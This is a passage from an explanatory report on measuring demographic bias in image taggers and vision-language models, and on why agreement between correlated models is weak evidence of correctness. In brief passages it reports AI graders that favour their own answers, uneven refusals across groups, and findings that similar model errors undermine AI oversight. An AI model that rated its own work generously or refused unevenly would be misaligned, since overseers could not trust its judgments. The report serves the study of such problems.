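The follow-up also shows that error rates depend heavily on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Like discarding refusals, this leaves out many of the faces on which the service does badly.

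### Six taggers with different vocabularies

Image taggers are harder to compare than face classifiers, which have only two possible answers, because a tagger returns a list of words and many different lists can be correct. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, compared six commercial taggers on 597 portraits of people in the same grey T-shirt with neutral expressions. The taggers' vocabularies ranged from 32 to 95 tags, so three researchers sorted all the tags into 16 themes, such as hair, clothing, emotion and occupation. A picture counted as "man" or "woman" if it had more tags of that gender than of the other.

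| Tagger | Men labelled as men (%) | Women labelled as women (%) | Pictures with no clear gender label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 23 | 87 | 201 |
| Clarifai | 100 | 41 | 110 |
| Google | 50 | 3 | 439 |
| Imagga | 98 | 0.3 | 131 |
| Microsoft | 98 | 4 | 150 |
| Watson (IBM) | 41 | 40 | 329 |

About 99% of the "man" labels from Google's tagger were correct, as were all of its "woman" labels, but it labelled only ten people as women. The published figures imply that it gave no clear gender label to about 96% of the women and 50% of the men. Watson left similar shares of women and men without a clear gender label, but when it did give one, it was wrong for roughly 14% of the women and 2% of the men. Watson therefore looks fairer than Google in an audit that counts only missing labels, but less fair in one that counts only wrong labels.

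Taggers with similar general vocabularies did not reliably share similar biases. Across the 16 themes, Amazon's tags were closer to Google's than to any other tagger's, with an average distance of 0.05, compared with 0.69 between Google and Microsoft. Yet Amazon labelled 329 people as women and Google labelled ten. Both taggers mostly listed parts of the face, which made their descriptions similar overall and obscured the difference in their gender labels.

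The comparison also revealed a problem that measuring gaps between groups can miss. Imagga used words such as "attractive" or "handsome" for 98% of the portraits, and Clarifai did so for 72%. Both used proportionally more of these tags for women, which a test of either tagger alone would find. But these judgments would be out of place in a neutral description even without that gap. Amazon, Microsoft and Watson never used such tags, which shows that a tagger can describe a portrait without them. Kyriakou and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers similarly found inflated hotel ratings on Booking.com by comparing them with the ratings on two other sites.

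However, only a comparison with the pictures' own labels can show which tagger is right. Imagga tagged all three of the study's example portraits, which were of women, with "man" and two of them with "beard". These mistakes are recognizable without counting how many taggers agreed.

### The same people in a garage and a bridal shop

*To "See" is to Stereotype* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2020), by the same research group, then tested whether surroundings change the labels. The researchers cut the 597 people out of their portraits and placed each in front of eight backgrounds, four stereotypically feminine and four stereotypically masculine. They gave the resulting 4,776 matched images to five of the six taggers in December 2019. The table shows how many people two of the taggers labelled as women or men. The correct numbers in every row are 307 women and 290 men.

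| Background | Clarifai: women | Clarifai: men | Amazon: women | Amazon: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 359 | 329 | 67 |
| Wedding dress shop | 370 | 115 | 9 | 46 |
| Baby nursery | 217 | 325 | 40 | 148 |
| Sports bar | 250 | 307 | 31 | 43 |
| Mechanic's garage | 17 | 404 | 0 | 208 |

Clarifai's labels followed the stereotype in the two most strongly gendered settings. In the dress shop, it recognized nearly all the women but also labelled about 70 men as women. In the garage, it recognized only about 16 of the 307 women. Amazon instead mostly stopped using gender labels. Taggers return a limited number of tags, so words such as "machine" may have displaced words about the person. Watson gave no gender label to anyone in five of the eight settings.

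Amazon nearly always recognized the dress shop and the garage, but it labelled hardly anyone as a woman in either, so the dress shop did not have the same effect on it as on Clarifai. A test of Clarifai alone might have suggested that a tagger that recognizes backgrounds will inevitably use them to guess gender. Amazon still showed some stereotyping, since its "man" labels rose from 67 to 208 in the garage.

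Barlas and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against fairness, because the tagger with the more human-like stereotypes was also better at recognizing gender. Two taggers are a weak basis for that conclusion, and some of the results do not fit it. Clarifai labelled more people as women in the sports bar than in the nursery, and it recognized women as accurately in the bar as in the dress shop. Each setting was a single photograph, so its colours or lighting may have affected the labels as much as its stereotype did.

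Google is missing from the experiment because it removed all gender tags from its service in February 2020, on the grounds that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. The change prevents wrong gender labels, but Google would also score perfectly in an audit that counted only gender errors, even if its tagger applied words such as "cute" or "intelligence" unequally to men and women. Clarifai's tagger, for example, applied "intelligence" to 55 of the original portraits, 53 of which showed men.

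### Recent comparisons

Current audits mostly test generative models, which are more capable than the old taggers but give answers that are harder to compare.

In *Brown Like Chocolate*, Yongsatianchot and Sailamul (2025) tested two small GPT models and two small Gemini models on generated pictures of two women side by side. They asked the models, in English or Thai, which cake, macaron, dessert or drink each woman would be. In the main test, a Thai woman with tan skin stood on the left in pink, next to a Thai woman with very light skin in blue. Asked in Thai about cakes, GPT-4.1-mini chose a brown cake, such as chocolate, for the tan woman every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that GPT models associate tan skin with brown foods more strongly than Gemini models do.

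Their own checks undermine that ranking. When the women swapped places, GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 100% to 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 30% to 75%. Averaged over both positions, the rates are 57.5% and 52.5%, a difference of two answers in 40. Brown answers also became more common in nearly every case when both women wore white. When the tan woman appeared alone, the models almost never chose a brown cake in English, though three of the four often did in Thai.

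The study is good evidence that models sometimes connect skin tone with brown food, and that the language of the question matters. It does not reliably show which company's models do this more, because each percentage is based on only 20 answers, four for each of five pictures. The percentages also cover only the tan woman, so measuring a gap between groups would require the rate for the light-skinned woman as well.

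Comparing models can show that one is more cautious than another. In *How LLMs See People*, Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves asked Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision to describe photographs of celebrities objectively, without assuming anything beyond what was visible. "Woman" and "man" were among Llama's three most frequent words, excluding common words such as "the". Qwen rarely used gendered words and wrote more about posture, clothing and accessories.

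Qwen does judge gender when asked directly. When Roxo and colleagues did so, it typically replied that a person appeared to be male, citing hairstyle and facial structure, and warned that these were not definitive. The study did not compare descriptions of women with descriptions of men, so it shows a difference in the models' vocabulary but not whether either model describes the two groups differently. It also compared 300 descriptions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, and used different methods to group their words into topics. The models probably do differ in how often they mention gender, but the differences in topics could partly come from the methods.

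The third study, *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), compared models to choose one for measuring skin tone. Three models and 60 volunteers rated skin tone on a ten-step scale, using photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. The table gives the average error in steps and how often the rating fell in the correct band when the scale was divided into three.

| Rater | Average error (steps) | Correct band (%) | Missing answers (%) |
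|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71 | 26 |
| Average volunteer | 1.46 | 59 | – |

The last column is derived from the number of usable answers, which excludes refusals and invalid replies. GPT-4o mini's score therefore leaves out about a quarter of its attempts. If these were mostly difficult pictures, the model is worse than its score suggests. The scores also average over all skin tones, so they do not show whether a model rates dark skin less accurately than light skin, which matters for a tool meant to detect colour bias.

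Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to rate 2,515 portraits from three image generators. The prompts described people in 210 occupations from high-income or low-income families. The low-income portraits were darker on average by 1.6 steps for GPT-5's image generator, 1.5 for Gemini's and 0.8 for Grok's. Averaging over that many portraits mostly cancels random rating errors, but it would not remove a consistent error, such as GPT-5 mini choosing darker ratings for people in shabby clothes. The researchers could have tested for this by having Gemini rate the same portraits, since it had done almost as well on the photographs.

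### When one model differs from the rest

A difference between models can mean that a bias is avoidable, as with Microsoft's improved classifier. It can also mean that the models use different words, or that one is more cautious or less accurate. A model that does better on one measure may do worse on another, as the comparison of CLIP and OpenCLIP showed.

The model that disagrees with the others can be the only one that is right. Suppose that five models always call a woman in scrubs "a nurse" and a sixth always replies that her job is not visible. VISTA would give the sixth model a suspicion score of 1 and the other five scores well below the threshold, so a reviewer who trusted the score would change the only justified answer. Similarly, Amazon was the outlier among the taggers because it labelled most of the women as women, while Imagga and Microsoft each labelled well over a hundred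 of them as men.

A model can also show bias by refusing requests about some groups more often than others. In the VISTA study, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the requests about pictures of Asian people, which the other models answered normally. Declining to guess someone's character from a face is a good policy only if it applies to everyone, but refusal rates in the study ranged from 0% to 65% between groups.

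A model may show only a small gap between groups because it is bad at interpreting images. Malik and colleagues tested whether five models attributed personality traits to people in photographs. Four of them gave women an average or below-average probability of having every negative trait, and one did not. That model could be fairer, or it could be so bad at telling women from men that its answers hardly depend on gender. Asking all five models to identify something visible, such as glasses or a beard, would help distinguish these explanations, because a small gap is weak evidence of fairness if the model fails that test.

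When one model's answer differs from the others, how to judge it depends on what the answer is about. With a photograph of a woman in scrubs, a reviewer can check the colour of the scrubs against the picture, but needs an external reference for her gender or job. If the models disagree about whether she is honest, the correct answer is that the photograph cannot show this, even if only one model gives that answer.

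## How much does agreement between models prove?

When several models give the same answer about a photograph, their agreement proves less if they tend to make mistakes on the same photographs. The mathematics behind this goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority of voters picks the correct one of two options.

Suppose three models each choose correctly between "doctor" and "nurse" for 80% of photographs, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one model does not make a mistake by another more likely. All three would be right for 0.8³ = 51.2% of the photographs, and exactly two would be right for 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority would be right for 89.6%. A majority of nine such models would be right for 98.0%.

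Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and approaches certainty, if the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. A model can be right most of the time overall and still be wrong most of the time about one group of people. The CLIP model that Yasser and colleagues studied labelled 78% of female doctors "nurse". With that error rate, a majority vote of three independent models would label 88% of female doctors "nurse", and a vote of nine would mislabel 97%.

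### When errors overlap

Showing each model the photograph separately prevents the models from influencing each other, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the votes of people who never communicate are usually still correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence or concepts. For vision-language models, these causes include the photograph itself, which may be misleading, and similar captions in their training data.

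Suppose that four-fifths of the photographs are easy and each model gets 95% of them right. The other fifth show people in jobs that are unusual for their gender, and each model gets only 20% of those right. The models' errors are independent within each group, but have a correlation of 0.56 across the whole collection. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority answer of three models is right 81.5% of the time, instead of the 89.6% expected if their errors were independent across the whole collection. With a thousand models, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, because it would get almost every easy photograph right and almost every hard one wrong.

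Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If the models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula assumes two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The table applies the formula to two models that each get 20% of photographs wrong.

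| Error correlation | Both models wrong (%) | One model's errors that disagreement exposes (%) | Models agree (%) | Agreed answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80 | 68 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 60 | 76 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40 | 84 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

As the correlation rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement becomes less reliable. A tester who doesn't have the correct answers sees only the agreement rate and might well find 84% more reassuring than 68%.

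When two models have different error rates, the correlation between their errors cannot reach 1, so a moderate figure can be the highest possible. If one model errs on 10% of photographs and the other on 5%, they can both be wrong on at most 5%. In that case the correlation is only 0.69, but comparing the models reveals none of the better model's errors, because the worse model is wrong on the same photographs. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 0.5% of photographs.

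A more accurate second model can reduce false agreement as much as a more independent one. If two models each err on 20% of photographs and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both give the same wrong answer on 12% of photographs. Halving the correlation cuts this to 8%. So does replacing one of them with a model that errs on 10% of photographs, if the correlation stays at 0.5.

### Nine models, about two votes

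For larger groups, a common summary is the effective number of votes. If $k$ models have a mean error correlation of $\varphi$ over all pairs, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling. It gives the number of independent voters whose average would be as noisy as that of $k$ correlated ones, assuming that all pairs are about equally correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, three models count as 1.5 independent voters, and adding more models can never raise the count above two.

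Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In a text-only test, the models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five already averaged 1.96.

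The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Three more sophisticated standard methods of combining the votes did little to close this gap, and the two that gave stable results closed at most 11% of it on any dataset.

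The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. Models that erred independently would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Every model was also wrong on another 22 items, but they split between the two wrong answers, so a comparison would at least have flagged those items. Unanimity was still useful evidence, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where any model dissented.

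Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation between the models' errors, although many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes. The result was similar on two other sets of sentences (2.35 and 2.48 votes), and rewording the prompt barely changed it. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

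A single model can also repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a leading model's most consistent answers to a set of very hard science questions were wrong 48% of the time. In an exploratory check, models from other providers often made the same confident errors.

### Pairing models from different families

Comparing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's test. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and averaged 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the best models tended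 to fail on the same items.

Gorbett and colleagues studied this question with 15 open language models from five families, which judged whether written claims were true. They examined the models' yes-or-no answers and trained two types of probe, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal values whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

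The benefit is so small because about half of the false agreement came from the formula's $p_1p_2$ term, which depends only on the error rates, so a modest fall in correlation could remove only about one percentage point. Two of the families also had just one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs.

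Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families is little help in predicting how well one will catch the other's mistakes. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing a pair by measuring its accuracy and shared errors on material similar to what it will check. Their figures come from text, and the family comparison uses probes rather than written answers, so the correlations between vision-language models need to be measured separately.

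### Proving shared errors without the correct answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without them that at least some shared errors exist:

1. Pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is less than 72, and its complement that 61 is greater than 72.
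2. Ask each model about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if the tester does not know which. If two models both do this, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs for which it happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement cannot be lower:

$$CF = P(\text{both models accept both claims}) \le FA$$

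If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those, the floor is 6% but the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct response without the answers.

Nor can the method put a useful upper limit on the errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that if the models' answers are the only information, every other claim on which they agree could be false. On three of their four test sets, between 8% and 37% of what two models' written answers jointly accepted was false, and the floor could certify only 2% to 11%. (These are medians over pairs of models, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes".)

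A tester could try this on the corridor photograph by asking, in separate conversations, whether the woman is a nurse and whether she is not a nurse. Two models that answered "yes" to both would share an error. But the check is weakest against the most consistent biases. Models with a firm stereotype would answer "yes" and then "no", so the floor could be zero even if they called every female doctor a nurse. Language models also often contradict themselves when a sentence contains a negation, so some of the errors the check finds might have little to do with the photograph.

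A higher floor on the rate of false agreement for one group would not prove that its true rate is higher either. If the floor is 6% for women and 2% for men, the true rates could still be 7% for women and 9% for men.

### What averaging and voting do to a group gap

An audit compares group gaps rather than single answers, and the gap of model $i$ can be written as

$$g_i = s + d_i$$

where $s$ is the part of the gap that all the models share and $d_i$ is the model's own part. Subtracting one model's gap from another's cancels the shared part:

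$$g_i - g_j = d_i - d_j$$

Averaging over $k$ models leaves the shared part in place:

$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i$$

If the parts of the bias specific to each model scatter around zero, they mostly cancel in a large group, and the average approaches the shared bias $s$. Adding models makes the average a more precise estimate of $s$ but does not remove that bias.

For example, the three hypothetical models from the start use "nurse" for women 30, 32 and 35 percentage points more often than for men, an average gap of 32.3 points. A tester who treated this average as normal would score them at −2.3, −0.3 and +2.7. The first model would then seem to favour "nurse" for men, although it uses the word far more often for women. With matched images, the tester can compare each gap with zero instead.

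Suppose we combine three models' answers by majority vote, and each model gets 20% of women and 5% of men wrong. The majority is wrong when at least two of the models are. If their errors are independent within each group, the probability of this is $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$, where $p$ is each model's error rate for that group. The last row of the table shows the result if all three models instead make their errors on exactly the same women.

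| | Women wrong (%) | Men wrong (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 20 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Majority, independent errors | 10.4 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 14 |
| Majority, identical errors on women | 20 | 0.7 | 19.3 | 28 |

If the models' errors are independent, voting removes 86% of the errors on men and 48% of those on women. This narrows the gap between the two error rates, but the ratio of the error rate on women to that on men rises from 4 to about 14. The ratio rises because the vote is wrong only when two models fail together, which roughly squares each error rate. If the models share their errors on women, voting reduces errors only on men, and both the gap and the ratio grow.

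The effective number of votes would not reveal the bias in the independent case. Over equal numbers of women and men, the error correlation is only about 0.05, so the three models count as 2.7 votes, nearly the full three, even though they all have the same 15-point gap. Low error correlation means that the models fail on the same individuals only slightly more often than chance would predict, but they can still all fail more often on one group.

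Sending disagreements to a human reviewer would work better than voting here. If the models' errors were independent, the models would disagree about 48% of the women and 14% of the men. If the reviewer corrected all of these, errors would remain for 0.8% of the women and about 0.01% of the men. But the reviewer would have to check almost half of the pictures of women. And if the models all made the same errors on women, none of those errors would cause a disagreement.

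Real image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten classifiers on the FairFace portraits and averaged each group's outputs. The classifiers in a group had the same design and training data but different random starting points. On the task of judging whether someone was at least 40, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points compared with a typical member of the group. It also widened the gap between how often men and women received the favoured answer, by 2.2 points.

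When the task was to label gender, though, averaging raised accuracy by 1.4 points and slightly narrowed one of the gaps between younger and older people. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven benefits to the ten classifiers' predictions varying more for some groups than for others. Adjusting the decision threshold afterwards removed much of the unfairness while keeping the gain in accuracy. These were older, specialized classifiers, and ten copies of one design are more alike than models from different developers, so the effects may differ in size in current vision-language models.

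### Two image tasks where consensus worked

Two studies from 2026 found that the consensus of vision-language models can be very accurate. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on eye charts in which the letter E points left, right, up or down. It ran each chatbot in a fast mode and a thinking mode, and the eight combinations ranged in accuracy from 43.0% to 97.0%. The more often a combination agreed with the majority of all the readings, the more accurate it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.998.

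This worked because the correct answer usually had more votes than any single wrong one. On the chart where every E pointed up, the fast modes of Claude and Gemini got every E wrong, and the average accuracy of the eight combinations was only 50%. But Claude mostly read "up" as "down", while most of Gemini's errors across the charts were answers of "right", so the wrong votes were split and "up" could win without a clear majority.

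Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation of 0.998 is slightly inflated because each combination's readings helped form the consensus. It also rests on only eight points. Consistency within a model was far less informative. In fast mode, Gemini gave every E on a uniform chart the same direction 96% of the time, but it was the least accurate of the four models.

The chart where every E pointed right shows how agreement could mislead. Several of the models tended to answer "right" when unsure, so a model could do well on that chart without reading it properly. Similarly, models that call every woman in scrubs "nurse" would agree with each other, and be correct, if the images showed only female nurses. The eye-chart test could reveal the models' habit because it also included charts where the Es pointed in the other three directions.

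The other study, *Composition, Not Conversation* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), used 11 open vision-language models to grade answers to questions about images. On 400 conversations, their majority verdict matched the human verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single model. When all 11 agreed, they matched the human verdict 99.1% of the time.

Diversity of developers does not explain this success, since eight of the 11 graders were Qwen models. The task was much easier than judging a photograph from scratch, because each grader received a reference answer that people had written and checked, and only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same thing. The reference answer also made a misconception that all the graders shared about the image less likely to affect the result.

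Voting can also cancel the graders' main faults. Some were much more lenient than others, and every one favoured its own answers, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. These faults are the models' own parts $d_i$ in the earlier formula. The other ten graders can outvote a model that overrates its own answers, but voting would not have corrected excessive leniency shared by all 11.

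### How scattered the wrong answers are

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, give a more exact condition for trusting agreement. Let $P$ be the share of votes for the correct answer, and suppose that no wrong answer has a share greater than $(1-P)/L$, where $L$ measures how scattered the errors are. No wrong answer can then receive more than $1/L$ of the votes, so any answer with a larger share must be correct. If the errors always divide evenly between two wrong answers, $L$ is 2 and any answer with over half of the votes is correct. If all the errors go to one wrong answer, $L$ is 1 and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

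A forced choice between "doctor" and "nurse" has only one wrong answer, so $L$ is always 1. An eye chart has three wrong directions, so wrong answers can differ. Letting the models name any occupation would also allow different wrong answers, but it would not help if they all shared a stereotype and still chose "nurse".

Khanbayov and Kurban measured the scatter for three vision-language models reading data charts. They drew each chart in eight styles without changing the data, so they knew the correct answers and could compare a model's answers across the versions. When a model's most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50. A threshold based on those medians would require 67% to 75% agreement and could still miss errors, because in about half the cases the wrong answers were less scattered than the median.

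The researchers also trained a model on its own most common answers, treating them as correct. Accuracy fell in all five runs. The researchers explain that this training rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right, so it can concentrate errors that would otherwise have been scattered. The experiment compared a model only with itself, but developers run a similar risk when they train a model on answers that several models agree on.

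### When the photograph does not contain the answer

Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a correct answer and that each voter has some ability to find it. Many judgments about people in photographs do not meet the second condition. The photograph of the woman in the corridor contains no evidence of whether she is honest, so adding models cannot bring the majority closer to the truth.

If models nevertheless agree about strangers' honesty more than chance would predict, something other than honesty must explain it, such as a shared association with certain faces. The CLIP models discussed earlier, for example, learned similar human first impressions from separately collected data. Strong agreement on an unwarranted inference is therefore a reason to suspect a shared bias.

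Questions about values are less extreme, because the content often provides some evidence, but people may disagree about how to interpret it. *MAVEN* (2026), a framework for assessing the social values expressed in multimodal content, used the majority vote of three vision-language models for its first set of labels. Human checkers then changed 15.6% of those labels, ranging from 3.9% for democracy to 25.1% for peace. The checkers could see the models' labels, which may have made them more likely to accept a doubtful one. The true rate of disagreement between people and the three-model majority could therefore be higher.

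## How independent are models from different developers?

Checking one developer's model against another's is useful only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. In the text panels described in the last section, using models from different developers did little to reduce the overlap in their errors. Vision-language models also have to interpret a picture, so their errors could overlap more or less than those of text models.

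### Seventeen models from eight families

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the overlap for 17 open vision-language models from eight families, including Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo and LLaVA. The models answered short questions from three tests. VQAv2 covers everyday photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in the picture, and GQA has questions about objects and how they relate.

| Test | Questions | Error correlation within families | Error correlation between families | Effective dimension |
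|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 20,001 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.86 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.59 |
| GQA | 12,578 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.49 |

The effective dimension estimates how many separate patterns the models' errors follow. It is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between the models' errors. It would be 17 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

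Models from the same family are more alike than models from different families, but the difference is small compared with how much the families overlap. The average correlation across all 136 pairs on VQAv2 is about 0.55. The 17 models are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of votes, which measures something slightly different from the effective dimension. Eight models with a correlation of 0.53, one from each family, would also be equivalent to about 1.7. The other nine models add almost nothing, but removing them does not make the remaining eight more independent.

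Neither correlation shows exactly how much developers differ. The two Molmo entries are one model with different prompts, and three of the five Qwen2.5-VL entries are retrained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. These near-copies raise the correlation within families. The correlation between families may also be raised by links between them. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL count as separate families although the same company makes both, and one of the LLaVA models contains a language model from Mistral, which also makes Pixtral, another of the eight families.

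### One vote per family

Five of the 17 models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so this family strongly influences a majority vote. Bugaud addresses this by reducing each family's answers to one, then taking a vote across families.

Suppose the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL models call the woman in the corridor a nurse, and all the others call her a doctor. "Nurse" wins a simple vote nine to eight, but "doctor" wins a vote by family five to three. Bugaud also weights each vote by $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the voter's accuracy, so a model that is right 80% of the time counts more than three times as much as one that is right 60% of the time.

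The table compares this method with ordinary weighted voting and with some refinements. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Ordinary weighted vote | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| One vote per family | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| One vote per family, with extra weight for accurate families | 87.19 | 85.27 | 64.27 |
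| Reduced weight for large families | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
| Trained answer scorer | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |

Giving each model family one vote did worse than ordinary voting on two of the three tests. Bugaud emphasizes the method's success on "Misleading" questions, defined as those that the best single model gets right and the ordinary vote gets wrong. The ordinary vote therefore scores 0% on them by definition. Voting by family scores 26%, but these questions make up 2.5% of VQAv2, so they add about 0.65 percentage points to its overall accuracy.

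Family voting gives weak families more influence, and it is 1.5 points less accurate on easy questions, those that both the best model and the ordinary vote get right. These questions make up 47.7% of the test, so the overall loss is about 0.7 points, slightly more than the gain.

The winning answer to most of the Misleading questions is still wrong when the five Qwen2.5-VL models share a single vote, so several families must have made the same mistake on those questions. Bugaud blames the Misleading questions on models from one family outvoting the rest, but that is probably not the main reason.

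The last two methods in the table improved on ordinary voting in all three tests. One reduces the weight of models from large families without cutting each family to a single vote. It also gives more weight to families with a strong member. The other trains a small classifier to score each candidate answer by how many models and families support it and how accurate those models and families are.

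All these methods need questions with known answers to set the weights or train the classifier. Bugaud's argument for family voting also assumes that every family is right more than half the time. As with any majority vote, this may not be true for images of female doctors in scrubs.

### Accurate models and their remaining mistakes

Bugaud's models are all open, and most are small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of text models, found that better models have more in common when they fail. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time,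 compared with about 13% at random.

On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. The regression implies a much larger increase, about 13.5 points, when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, that increase was 5 points, while a shared company added 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability each model assigns to every answer.

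Some of this agreement may occur even if the models are independent. Some wrong answers are usually more plausible than others, so independent models would agree on them more often than if they picked wrong answers at random. The questions that strong models still miss may also be more likely to have faulty answer keys, and two models that both answer such a question correctly can be counted as agreeing on a wrong answer.

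A mix of easy and hard questions also produces correlated errors, as in the earlier example with photographs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) repeated the leaderboard analysis, accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. The unexplained correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if many models miss it, whatever the reason. Jo and colleagues showed this using 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, trained to predict people's incomes. When analysed alone, the forests seemed independent because the analysis treated their shared errors as difficult cases. When the researchers added other kinds of program that got some of those cases right, the correlation between the forests' errors reappeared.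 OpenAI's language models on Helm showed the same pattern.

The larger leaderboard provided better evidence of a real connection between models. Its mostly open models formed two clusters, which seemed to follow who had made the models and what they were based on. The clusters did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain all of the similarity there, but they could not tell whether the same was true for Helm.

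A comparison misses the same number of shared errors whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the shared errors come from similar training, a model trained differently might catch them. If the photographs would mislead any model, the tester needs an external reference.

### Failing for the same reason

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, tested small commercial models from three developers: GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each model answered 17,056 multiple-choice questions about everyday images three times, and Hou and colleagues counted it as wrong on a question only if all three answers were wrong. For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two models made the same number of errors, about half of each model's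 errors would be on questions the other also got wrong.

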